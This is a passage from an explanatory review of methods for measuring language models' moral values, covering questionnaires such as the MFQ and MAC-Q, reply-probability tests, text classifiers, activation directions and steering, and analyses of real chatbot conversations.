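In the table, each model's advice also supported fairness and care more often than loyalty and authority, which is the usual order of MFQ scores. These correlations could not detect this possible agreement because they compare models with one another on a single foundation. But the order may only reflect the choice of dilemmas, since someone who asks Reddit about a boss's decision probably has an unreasonable boss. Without people's answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can tell whether 0.28 is low for authority.

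### Values in everyday replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison within models. They studied the Big Five personality traits and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values (which include benevolence, tradition and power) rather than moral foundations. For each of eight open-weight models, they asked whether the values that ranked highest on a questionnaire also ranked highest in the model's replies to ordinary users.

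They measured the replies with Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby. Each question comes with five possible replies. The value labels are based on responses from 681 people, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires on values and personality. A reply was labelled "tradition", for example, if people who cared more about tradition also identified more with the reply, with a correlation of at least 0.30.

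A language model does not have to write anything in this test. The researchers calculate how probable each labeled reply is as the model's answer to the question. The score for a value *c* is

score(*c*) = average over questions of [average of log *P*(reply | question) over the replies labeled *c*].

Log probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable reply. Suppose one question has two replies labeled "benevolence", with log probabilities of −40 and −50, and another question has one such reply, at −35. The averages for the two questions are −45 and −35, so the benevolence score, which is the average of those two numbers, is −40. If the score for power is −55, benevolence ranks higher than power for this model.

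The 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their average correlation with the replies was only 0.31 for the longer version and 0.28 for the shorter one. The two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies.

0.74 is too high a standard, because the shorter questionnaire is largely an abridged version of the longer one. Haidt made the same objection when Smith and colleagues defended their short moral foundations scales.

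The labels are also noisy. About 46 people rated each reply, and with so few raters, a correlation of 0.30 or more would arise by chance about 2% of the time. There are 5,200 possible pairs of reply and value, so chance alone could produce around 110 of the dataset's 286 labels. The labels still carry some information, since people whose ratings were not used to assign them also tended to give similar ratings to replies with the same value label. But the noise lowers the highest agreement that any model could reach.

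The formula also fails to adjust for the question. If the replies labeled "tradition" happen to belong to questions where every reply is long and improbable, tradition will rank low whatever the model values. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities per token, which corrects for length, and the gap remained. Subtracting the average for all five replies to the same question would be a better correction.

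In all four model families in the study, the larger of the two models gave replies that agreed better with both values questionnaires. For the 40-item version, the average correlation was 0.44 for the larger models and 0.18 for the smaller ones. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 0.72, about the level of agreement between the two questionnaires. The low overall average may therefore not hold for more capable models, though four pairs are not many and the personality results showed no such consistent pattern.

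### Recognizable items

A model may answer a questionnaire consistently because it recognizes what the items are about. A statement that someone has a forgiving nature is obviously about agreeableness, and a model trained to be agreeable can answer accordingly. If a user asks whether to bring their girlfriend to a weekly film night with a friend, the model's reply may express the same trait much less obviously.

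Song and colleagues showed models individual items and asked whether each one measured a given value or trait. They scored the answers with F1, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every true match and reports no false ones. The average was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the labeled replies. They take the low score to mean that it is hard to recognize what the replies measure. It could also mean that some labels are wrong, because a model that correctly saw no connection would then be marked as having missed one.

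A second experiment avoids this ambiguity. The researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their subject less obvious. For example, an item that called someone talkative now describes a person who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. On the original personality items, the trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's ratings. On the rewritten items it accounted for 24%, and the figure fell in all eight models. On the values items, the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance. Scores on the rewritten questionnaires also agreed better with the replies.

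Part of the apparent consistency probably comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In four models tested before and after this training, the share of variation that the values explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but stayed at 45% on the rewritten ones.

Most MFQ items are just as transparent, and Jung and colleagues' paraphrases did not disguise them. For the Moral Foundations Vignettes, Clifford and colleagues kept only scenes whose foundation most raters could identify. A high care score on either instrument may therefore show that a model can recognize that a question is about care and that caring is the approved answer.

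Recognition may also explain why models seem good at playing characters. When a prompt assigned a gender, age, political side or level of education, the models' answers to the 40-item values questionnaire mostly shifted in the same direction as the differences between real Europeans. The average similarity was 0.60 on the questionnaire but −0.03 in the replies, where 1 means the same pattern of shifts and 0 an unrelated one. A prompt that raises a model's loyalty score may therefore not make its other behavior more loyal.

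### Hypocrisy or two different instruments

An earlier study of this kind, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. It also tested Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which did not give valid answers. Compared with people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed on the MFQ did not match their judgments of the vignettes. Jung and colleagues reverse these findings in their summary, reporting reasonable validity and low reliability.

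Nunes and colleagues call this mismatch hypocrisy, which they define as a conflict between an abstract value and a judgment of a concrete case. They acknowledge that the definition is partly their own choice and that "deception" is probably the wrong word for what a language model does.

The charge of hypocrisy holds only if both instruments measure the same value, but the MFQ's fairness items are mostly about equality, while the fairness vignettes are about cheating. A model that cares little about inequality but condemns cheating could score low on the first and high on the second without contradicting itself. The care items and care vignettes are closer in content, so a large gap between those scores would be harder to explain this way.

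People's answers to the two instruments tend to agree, which is the best argument that models' answers should agree too. But the agreement in people is far from perfect, so a model's gap should be compared with the gaps found in people. Suppose that loyalty scores on the two instruments correlate at 0.4 among people, and that a model is one standard deviation above the human average on the MFQ and half a standard deviation below it on the vignettes. People with that MFQ score would average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on the vignettes, with a standard deviation of 0.92 around that figure. The model scores 0.9 below it, but about one in six of those people would score at least that far below it too, so the gap would be poor evidence of hypocrisy in either a person or a model.

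### What people's scores predict

The work on advice lacks the same comparison, because Jung and colleagues' human participants filled in the questionnaires but gave no advice on the dilemmas. Nobody knows how well the MFQ would have predicted their advice. General attitudes usually predict a person's behavior in a single situation weakly, but they predict average behavior across many situations better. If people's care scores correlated at only 0.2 with their advice, a correlation of 0.1 among 16 models would not show that the MFQ works worse for models.

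Song and colleagues held out some of the people who had rated the replies in Value Portrait and found that these people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with. That connection is weak or missing in most of the models. But the tests differed somewhat, because the people rated how much a finished reply resembled their own thinking, while the researchers measured how likely a model was to produce it. The researchers could also ask the models to rate the replies. If a model's ratings matched its questionnaire scores but its probabilities did not, the gap would be between how it judges replies and how it produces them.

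Neither study includes a model released in 2026. Song and colleagues list seven earlier studies of the gap between questionnaires and behavior, and only the one by Jung and colleagues covers moral foundations. Applying Song and colleagues' method to the strongest closed models would require the probabilities of whole replies, which the models' developers have but often do not share with outside researchers.

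## Finding foundations in text and inside the network

Researchers can also drop the questionnaire and keep the foundations as categories. They can label pieces of text by foundation, which would work on a language model's ordinary replies, or they can look for the foundations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers have found real differences with both methods between texts about, say, care and authority. But they choose the categories in advance, so finding them is weak evidence that morality divides along those lines, in people or in models.

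### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest way to label text is to count moral words. The first dictionary of these words had 324 entries and a later version has 2,014, according to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). Counting is easy but crude, since an advertisement that thanks loyal customers counts toward loyalty.

A trained classifier does better than word lists. Researchers build one by training a small language model such as BERT on texts that people have labeled. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) compares the two methods by their AUC on tweets, news and Reddit comments. AUC is the chance that a text with a given label scores higher than a text without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The word lists scored 0.54 to 0.69, and the best classifiers scored 0.83 to 0.85.

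Classifiers lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar text. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT classifiers on tweets. When the classifiers were trained on Reddit comments instead of other tweets, the F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.53 for care and from 0.54 to 0.28 for purity. They had evidently learned the vocabulary of one platform along with the moral categories. A chatbot's replies resemble neither tweets nor Reddit comments, so researchers would need people to label a sample of replies before using a classifier on them.

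### How far annotators agree

The Reddit corpus consists of 16,123 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday life. At least three trained students read each comment and marked which foundations it expressed. By the standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Fleiss's kappa, their agreement was mostly low. Rare labels push this measure down, so Trager and colleagues prefer an adjusted version. For a yes-or-no label it is

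adjusted kappa = 2 × (share of annotator pairs that agree) − 1.

The table gives the adjusted kappas for the corpus from *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) and the agreement those kappas imply. The first column of figures comes from label counts in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024), which left out comments whose annotators were unsure. Both studies merged equality and proportionality into fairness.

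| Label | Comments that got it by majority vote | Adjusted kappa | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 14.6% | 0.64 | 82% |
| Care | 12.5% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Authority | 4.9% | 0.78 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 3.1% | 0.82 | 91% |
| Purity | 2.1% | 0.83 | 92% |
| Any moral content | 27.8% | 0.38 | 69% |

Among the five foundations, rarer labels have higher adjusted kappas. The high figures for purity and loyalty therefore mostly reflect how seldom annotators used those labels. If two annotators each applied the purity label to 5% of comments at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the comments. Their adjusted kappa would be 0.81, only slightly below the actual figure of 0.83.

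The last row is more informative because the label is common. On nearly a third of the comments, two annotators disagreed about whether any foundation was present. Trager and colleagues picked their five main annotators from 27 trainees, partly for their consistency with one another, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

Some of the disagreement among annotators is systematic. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used a corpus of 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 annotators. They gave a BERT classifier an extra layer that learns each annotator's habits, and its average F1 score for predicting individual labels rose from 0.63 to 0.73. So annotators differ in stable ways that a single "correct" label for each text hides, either because they see morality differently or because they read the instructions differently.

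How researchers decide which labels are correct can also reverse a verdict on language models. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) counted a Reddit comment as expressing a foundation if at least one annotator had said so. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the purity comments and 54% of the loyalty comments, and they concluded that trained classifiers were still better. A month later, in *Beyond Human Judgment*, they used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and which labels were probably right. Against these labels, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 8% of the purity comments and 9% of the loyalty comments, while the average annotator missed more than half of each.

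The later method may make language models look more accurate than they are, because it counted the model as another annotator when estimating the right labels. Most comments had only three or four human annotators, so one more consistent annotator could pull the estimate toward its own answers. Using several language models does not remove the difficulty with purity either. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five models labeled moral stories, and their agreement on purity was only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

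Even accurate labels would show only which moral foundations a model's replies concern, not whether the model supports them. The Reddit corpus labels both respect for tradition and resentment of hierarchy as authority. If a user complains about his boss and the model advises him to refuse an unreasonable order, a classifier might label the reply as authority, even though the advice goes against it.

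### A direction for each foundation

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues looked inside 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models formed seven pairs, each with a base model trained only to predict text and a version of it trained further to follow instructions.

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers used the last token's list as a summary of the whole text. They fed the models the Moral Foundations Vignettes and similar scenes written by GPT-5-mini, at least 216 for each foundation. Another 216 scenes showed people breaking social conventions without doing anything immoral.

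To find a direction for care, they averaged the activations for the care scenes, subtracted the average for the comparison scenes, and scaled the result to a length of 1:

*v* = (*a* − *b*) / ‖*a* − *b*‖.

Here *a* is the average activation for the care scenes, *b* is the average for the comparison scenes, and ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the length of the difference. They did this separately at every layer.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the care average were (3, 5) and the comparison average (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text with the activation (2, 1) gets a care score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

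To check the directions on natural language, the researchers scored comments from the Reddit corpus. They kept only those that annotators had labeled confidently and with a single foundation, which removes the hardest cases. In every base model, comments about a foundation tended to score slightly higher on its direction than neutral comments. The median AUC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, even though the researchers used the best layer for each foundation. An AUC of 0.56 means that a randomly chosen loyalty comment scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one only 56% of the time. Such small differences hardly justify the paper's description of the models' moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment".

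The result for base models also limits what the directions can show about values. A model needs to recognize talk about purity to predict the next word of a sermon, whether or not it would advise anyone to be chaste.

### How the foundations lie relative to one another

The researchers then measured how far the models placed comments about one foundation from comments about another. The table shows the results beside the correlations among the Norwegians in Andersen and Dichas's study.

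| Foundations | Correlation between people's MFQ scores | Position in the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.67 | Nearly merged in all 14 |
| Purity and authority | 0.65 | Purity apart from the other foundations in 12 |
| Purity and loyalty | 0.64 | Purity apart from the other foundations in 12 |
| Fairness and care | 0.61 | Further apart than fairness and authority in 12 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.08 | Closer together than fairness and care in 12 |

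In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the distance between loyalty and authority was 0.07 times the typical spread of scores within a group, while the distance between purity and authority was 0.82 times that spread.

These results only partly fit the theory. Care and purity have distinct positions in nearly all the models, and loyalty and authority are close together, as expected of two binding foundations. But under the theory, purity should also be near loyalty and authority, and fairness should be near care, and neither is. If separate directions count as evidence for separate foundations, the near merger of loyalty and authority must count against there being five.

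But the two columns measure different things. Correlations across people show which concerns tend to be held together, while distances in a model depend on what the texts are about. A comment about prayer and one about military service use different words, even if people who value one usually value the other. Yu and colleagues warn that these distances are not a direct test of MFT as an account of human morality.

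They suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together because training rewards compliance. Instruction training can't be the main reason, since fairness was closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models too. A simpler explanation is that the models may have partly separated politics from everyday life. By Bulla and colleagues' counts, 88% of the authority comments and 73% of both the fairness and loyalty comments came from the political parts of the corpus, compared with 62% for purity and 56% for care.

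### What the sparse features respond to

A single direction can mix several ideas. To break it down, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few simpler parts:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + constant.

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder for the instruction-trained Llama-3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which only 64 are active for any token. For each foundation, the researchers took the ten features per layer whose directions were most similar to the foundation's direction. They collected the web texts that activated each feature most, and GPT-5.1 described what those texts had in common. Human reviewers corrected about 8% of the descriptions.

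Some features in Llama-3.1 8B are plausible components of a foundation, such as a care feature that responds to graphic accounts of suffering and another that responds to emotional distress. Others have little to do with morality, such as an "authority" feature that responds to job titles like "assistant professor" and a "fairness" feature that responds to the quality of evidence in medical studies. These features suggest that the directions partly track subject matter. The search found no clear loyalty features, which the researchers attribute to using only 50,000 documents.

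### Separable directions and the case against harm

Yu and colleagues conclude that the separable directions support a theory with several foundations over one based only on harm. This reasoning is partly circular, because the scenes were already sorted by topic. The GPT-5-mini prompt for new scenes about emotional harm even excluded authority roles and group rivalries. Real wrongs often violate several foundations at once. A soldier who deserts a wounded comrade, for example, is disloyal and disobedient, and leaves someone to suffer. Without such cases, the averages for the foundations are bound to differ.

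The same calculation would produce one direction for wrongs committed at school and another for wrongs committed at work. Both would probably sort new texts fairly well, even though Moral Foundations Theory has no separate foundation for either setting.

Separable directions are also compatible with dyadic morality. To extend Schein and Gray's comparison with musical genres, a network trained on recordings would presumably have separate directions for jazz and opera, even if listeners enjoyed both through the same mechanism.

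A better test would sort the same scenes by a rival set of categories, such as who the victim is, with the same number of scenes in each, and compute directions from those categories. If the rival directions separated new comments just as well, the foundations would have no special status. The foundation directions should also carry over to new topics, so that one computed from purity scenes about food picks out purity scenes about sex or religion.

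The scenes would also have to match in perceived harm. Yu and colleagues had 39 people rate how wrong some of the scenes were, but only to check that GPT-5-mini's scenes were about as bad as the originals. Researchers could have people rate every scene for harm and strangeness, then compare purity and loyalty scenes with the same ratings. If the model still distinguished the two groups, differences in harm or strangeness could not explain why. But the topics would still differ, so this would not show that purity affects how wrong the model rates an act.

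### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's answers. While the model reads a questionnaire item, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model toward the foundation, and a negative α pushes it away. They limited the push to 20% of an activation's usual length, which lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching MFQ-2 score changed almost in proportion to the push. For the instruction-trained Llama-3.1 8B, they report a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push moved a score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Pushing along the ten sparse features together had a larger effect in 17 of the 20 cases they tried.

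This is better evidence than separability, because a direction that merely accompanied moral topics would not have to affect the answers. But 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any response looks like a straight line if the push is small enough. The researchers also chose the layer where the score rose most steeply among those where the line fitted well, so even a random direction might pass fairly often. They report slopes only for the matching foundation. If a push toward care raised the loyalty and purity scores equally, it might just make the model agree with more statements.

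The researchers also pushed the models from authority toward care and gave them Schwartz's values questionnaire. Across six outcomes and 14 models, 76% of the changes went in the expected direction, though the outcomes overlap and chance would give about half. On a question about political views, only four models became more liberal, the direction the theory predicts, while six became more conservative and four hardly changed.

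Even a strong and specific effect would be compatible with both theories. A push toward purity could raise the model's wrongness ratings for impure acts directly, or it could raise them by making the acts seem more harmful. Researchers could test this by collecting separate ratings of harm and wrongness during steering. If the push raised the wrongness rating of the frozen chicken scene but left its harm rating unchanged, purity would be affecting the model's judgment independently of harm. If both ratings rose, and the wrongness rating fell back once the researchers suppressed a direction for harm, dyadic morality would describe that model better.

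## Measures built on other accounts of human morality

Some of the MFQ's faults, such as its mixed fairness scale, come from the theory behind it, so a questionnaire built on another theory might avoid them. Two alternative theories have questionnaires: morality as cooperation, which derives its moral categories from game theory, and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. These questionnaires separate some concerns that the MFQ combines, but they still have the problems that come from asking respondents to describe their own morality.

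### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) define morality as a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They identify moral categories by starting from nonzero-sum games, situations where both sides can gain. Any strategy that secures the shared gain should count as morally good. Avoiding predators helps people survive, but it is not a way of cooperating, so it should not count as a virtue.

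| Domain | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Passing on genes shared with relatives | Helping kin |
| Group | Coordinating with others | Loyalty, following local conventions |
| Reciprocity | Free riders | Returning favors, keeping promises |
| Heroism | Conflict over resources | Displaying strength or bravery |
| Deference | Conflict over resources | Yielding to the stronger side |
| Fairness | Conflict over something divisible | Sharing it |
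| Property | Conflict over resources | Respecting prior possession |

Suppose two equally strong people want a field worth 10 to either of them, and the loser of a fight would suffer harm worth 20. Each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 from fighting. If they split the field, each gets 5. If whoever got there first keeps it, someone who gets there first half the time also averages 5. On average, both rules leave people better off than fighting, so the theory predicts that people will approve of fairness and of respect for property.

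Four of the seven domains are solutions to this one problem of conflict. Game theory shows why each solution is beneficial, but not whether they form one moral category or four. Curry and colleagues themselves say there are "at least" seven types.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for the seven behaviors in ethnographic records of 60 societies. Wherever the records described how people judged one of these behaviors, people considered it good, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies. This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but it does not show that morality contains nothing else.

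### Curry's charges against MFT

Curry argues in *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that MFT has no foundation for family, reciprocity, heroism or property. He says it merges reciprocity, which deals with free riders, with fairness, which deals with dividing things. He also argues that two of its foundations, care and purity, are not types of cooperation. Care is too general, because people care for relatives, friends and strangers for different reasons. Purity comes from avoiding disease, which in his view is a cooperative problem only when someone puts others at risk, so coughing over other people is immoral but eating rotten fruit is not.

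Curry thinks these errors all arose because MFT's creators collected foundations without a theory for deciding what to include.

MFT's developers can accept part of this. They never claimed that their list was complete, and they had already named ownership as a candidate foundation. The MFQ-2 also splits fairness, but not in the way Curry does.

They have a better answer on purity, from Curry's own data. Morality as cooperation predicts that people will not consider purity morally relevant. But 1,042 British adults gave the MFQ's purity considerations an average relevance of 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 6, about the same as loyalty (3.77) and authority (3.89). Curry and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to contradict their prediction, but suggest that sympathy and disgust may be mechanisms that help to solve several cooperative problems.

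That suggestion brings the two theories closer together. MFT mainly classifies people's intuitive reactions, while morality as cooperation classifies the problems those reactions help solve. One reaction can help solve several problems, so the two lists can differ without either refuting the other.

### The cooperation questionnaire

The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q) follows the MFQ in having both relevance and judgment items. It has three of each per domain, 42 in all, and respondents answer on a slider from 0 to 100. Curry and colleagues chose the items from 154 candidates, using answers from 1,392 British adults, and then tested the chosen items on 469 Americans.

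The relevance half showed the seven expected factors in both countries, and its CFI passed the lenient threshold of 0.90. The judgment half's CFI fell below 0.90 in both. Among the Americans, a standard check found only five factors in the judgment half, with reciprocity merged into group and heroism into deference.

The two halves also failed to combine into seven scores. The best-fitting model had 14 factors, one for each domain in each format. Fairness shows why, since its relevance items are about favoritism and taking more than others, while its judgment items are about equal rights and inequality in society. The new questionnaire therefore shares the MFQ's format problem and part of its fairness problem.

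Some of the good fit may come from items that repeat each other. The relevance items for heroism are about whether someone acted heroically, showed courage or was brave. Their alpha among the Americans was 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.60 between items. The average for the MFQ care items discussed earlier was about 0.24.

The MAC-Q did not clearly predict other measures better than the MFQ did. It did better on scales about family, group, heroism and property, and worse on those about deference and fairness. The MAC-Q leaves out purity, and so loses information about religious people. Its relevance items accounted for 17% of the variation in how much people valued being devout, compared with 37% for the MFQ's.

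### A direct comparison in Turkey

In 2024, psychologists in Turkey published an independent comparison of the MFQ-2 and the MAC-Q. They gave 1,099 adults, who matched the Turkish population in age and gender, the MFQ-2 and only the relevance half of the MAC-Q, which had fitted best in the 2019 study and in an earlier Turkish one, *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*.

Both questionnaires showed the expected factors, six for the MFQ-2 (CFI = 0.990) and seven for the MAC-Q (CFI = 0.997). However, the models were exploratory, and these reach a good fit more easily than confirmatory ones. Five of the MFQ-2's 36 items, including three on authority, loaded more strongly on another foundation than on the one they were written to measure. The individualizing and binding groups of foundations correlated at 0.87 or more, so the researchers settled on a single overall factor,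 much as the answers from Ghana would suggest.

The researchers then compared how well each questionnaire predicted eight outcomes, including religiosity, politics, answers to reasoning puzzles and behavior in two games. In one game, participants could pay into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. In the other, they could give money to a stranger. The researchers used a lottery to select whose choices they would pay out.

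The MFQ-2 explained 12% of the variation on average and the MAC-Q 5%. Part of that difference may come from the answer scales. The questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty, one of the eight outcomes, used the same five-point scale as the MFQ-2, so people who tend to choose high numbers would score higher on both.

The order was reversed for the games. The total MAC-Q score correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the pool and 0.15 with gifts, while the total MFQ-2 score correlated at only 0.06 with contributions. A researcher who wants to predict generosity therefore has some reason to prefer the MAC-Q, but a correlation of 0.22 leaves about 95% of the variation in contributions unexplained.

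### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory is about what people want from life, and only partly about right and wrong. He defined values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide a person or group. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), he identified ten values from the answers of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and a later version of the theory has 19. The ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

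One item in Schwartz's 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a woman who considers it important to be rich, and respondents rate how much she is like them. Someone can answer "not at all like me" without thinking it is wrong to want money. A low score for power or hedonism is therefore not a moral judgment, and a high score for tradition does not mean that the respondent condemns people who break with it.

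The values form a circle, in the order listed above, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbors have compatible aims and opposites conflict. If the ten were evenly spaced, the correlation between two values separated by an angle θ would follow roughly

*r* = *a* + *b* cos θ.

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, neighboring values such as benevolence and universalism (36° apart) would correlate at 0.42, and opposites such as universalism and power at −0.30. Under Schwartz's theory, then, neighboring values should overlap, whereas in MFT a very high correlation between loyalty and authority counts against treating them as separate foundations. Schwartz's theory can still fail, for example if people who value power also tend to value universalism.

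The broad pattern holds better across countries than the exact scores do. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested a 21-item version of the questionnaire using European Social Survey data from 20 countries. They could separate only seven of the ten values. The questionnaire reached metric but not scalar invariance, so the countries' average scores were not comparable.

### Uses on language models

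Researchers have mostly used morality as cooperation to label text. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models classify passages by several theories' categories, including 2,436 ethnographic passages labeled with Curry's seven domains. Asking about all the categories in one prompt worked better than asking about each separately, and it matched or beat specially trained classifiers on theories other than MFT. This shows that models can recognize the domains in a text, but not how much weight the models give each domain. Few if any published studies seem to have given the MAC-Q itself to a language model.

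Schwartz's questionnaires have been used more, and Song and colleagues found that the resulting scores agreed only weakly with models' everyday replies. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a ranking instead of ratings. They had 12 models and 35 people sort 140 statements, written to cover Schwartz's values, into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column holds a fixed number of statements, so no participant can give every statement a high priority.

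The people's rankings formed three shared viewpoints, which the researchers used to work out which statements belong close together. The models' arrangements of the statements matched the people's poorly, with a similarity of at most 0.37 on a scale where 1 is identical. But the researchers derived each model's arrangement from random differences between ten runs, so it is weak evidence of the model's values. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking in every run, so they had no arrangement to compare.

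A simpler comparison avoids that problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it matched best, and the median correlation was 0.14. This may be low partly because the models' rankings are unstable, which limits how closely they can match any human viewpoint. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one temperature setting and 0.30 at the other.

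### The instruments side by side

Measures built on other theories can also be politically loaded. In *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (2024), van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues found that more conservative participants scored higher on deference in samples from the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and an international online population. *Less Is Moral* (2026) notes that deference is the counterpart of MFT's authority. The MAC-Q's group items, however, are worded less politically than the MFQ's loyalty items, because they mention community rather than country. Piurko, Schwartz and Davidov reported in 2011 that, among Schwartz's values, universalism and benevolence were associated with the left, and tradition and conformity with the right, in many of the countries they studied.

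| Instrument | Factor structure | Comparability across populations | Political loading | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ | Five factors fit best, but poorly | Fails most tests | Binding scores go with conservatism | Many studies, little agreement with advice |
| MFQ-2 | Six factors fit better, but loyalty is mixed | Good for loadings, poor for purity averages | Similar, and equality items are close to economic policy | Models resemble Americans more than Chinese people |
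| MAC-Q | Seven factors in the relevance half only | Factors found in three countries, averages untested | Deference goes with conservatism | Almost only text labeling |
| Schwartz's questionnaires | Circle of overlapping values | Loadings comparable, averages mostly not | Several values divide left from right | Weak agreement with everyday replies |

For research on people, the MFQ-2 and the relevance half of the MAC-Q are better choices than the old MFQ. For language models, the MAC-Q would add scores for family, reciprocity and property that the MFQ cannot give, but nobody yet knows what those scores would predict.

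### Faults that belong to self-report

A tendency to agree with statements would distort the MAC-Q in a new way, because its only reverse-scored items are the three judgment items on property. A model that answered 80 to every judgment item would score 80 on the other six domains and 20 on property. It would appear to be loyal, brave and fair but to have little respect for ownership.

Forcing a choice between two options prevents a model from agreeing with every item, but its answers can still depend on the order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and asked which act was worse. Each set contained seven kinds of violation, and in 36 of 60 sets the model's choices fitted a consistent ranking of all seven. Random choices would do so only about 0.2% of the time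 (7!/2²¹). But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or left no consistent ranking. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second mildest in Grok's ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest. For three of them, that ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging over both orders is still sensible, but the result describes a tendency across many scenes and poorly predicts the model's choice in any one of them.

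These measures share other faults with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A model can still recognize that a question is about bravery, and repeated runs of one model are still not a sample of respondents. Schwartz's portraits make one problem worse, because they ask how much the person described is "like you", and it is unclear what a language model should compare that person with.

Changing the theory also leaves a gap between stated values and behavior. The MAC-Q's small advantage in the Turkish games may not carry over to language models, because the people in those games might have had to give up real money, while a model that shares out imaginary money gives up nothing.

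## Measures built from what models do

Researchers can also infer a model's values from its ordinary replies, its choices in dilemmas or the advice it gives. This avoids the main weakness of questionnaires, their reliance on a model's description of itself. But almost all of these measures use another language model to label the responses, and few have predicted behavior in a clearly different setting.

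### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's chatbot Claude expresses to its users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and had a small Claude model remove those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values it found in the chatbot's side of each conversation. A value could be any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to shape a reply, whether stated or implied.

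This produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit content.

The categories come from the conversations rather than from a theory of human morality, so the method can find values that the MFQ leaves out. However, the most common values mostly describe an assistant's job, and values closer to the moral foundations, such as filial piety, are rare. Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of the conversations, or fewer than about 125 of them.

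The weakest step is deciding whose value a reply expresses. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it is hardly evidence that Claude is devout. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their prompt also told the labeling model to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values. In 20.1% of supportive exchanges where the user expressed a value, they found the same value in the assistant's replies, and some of that mirroring may come from the instruction.

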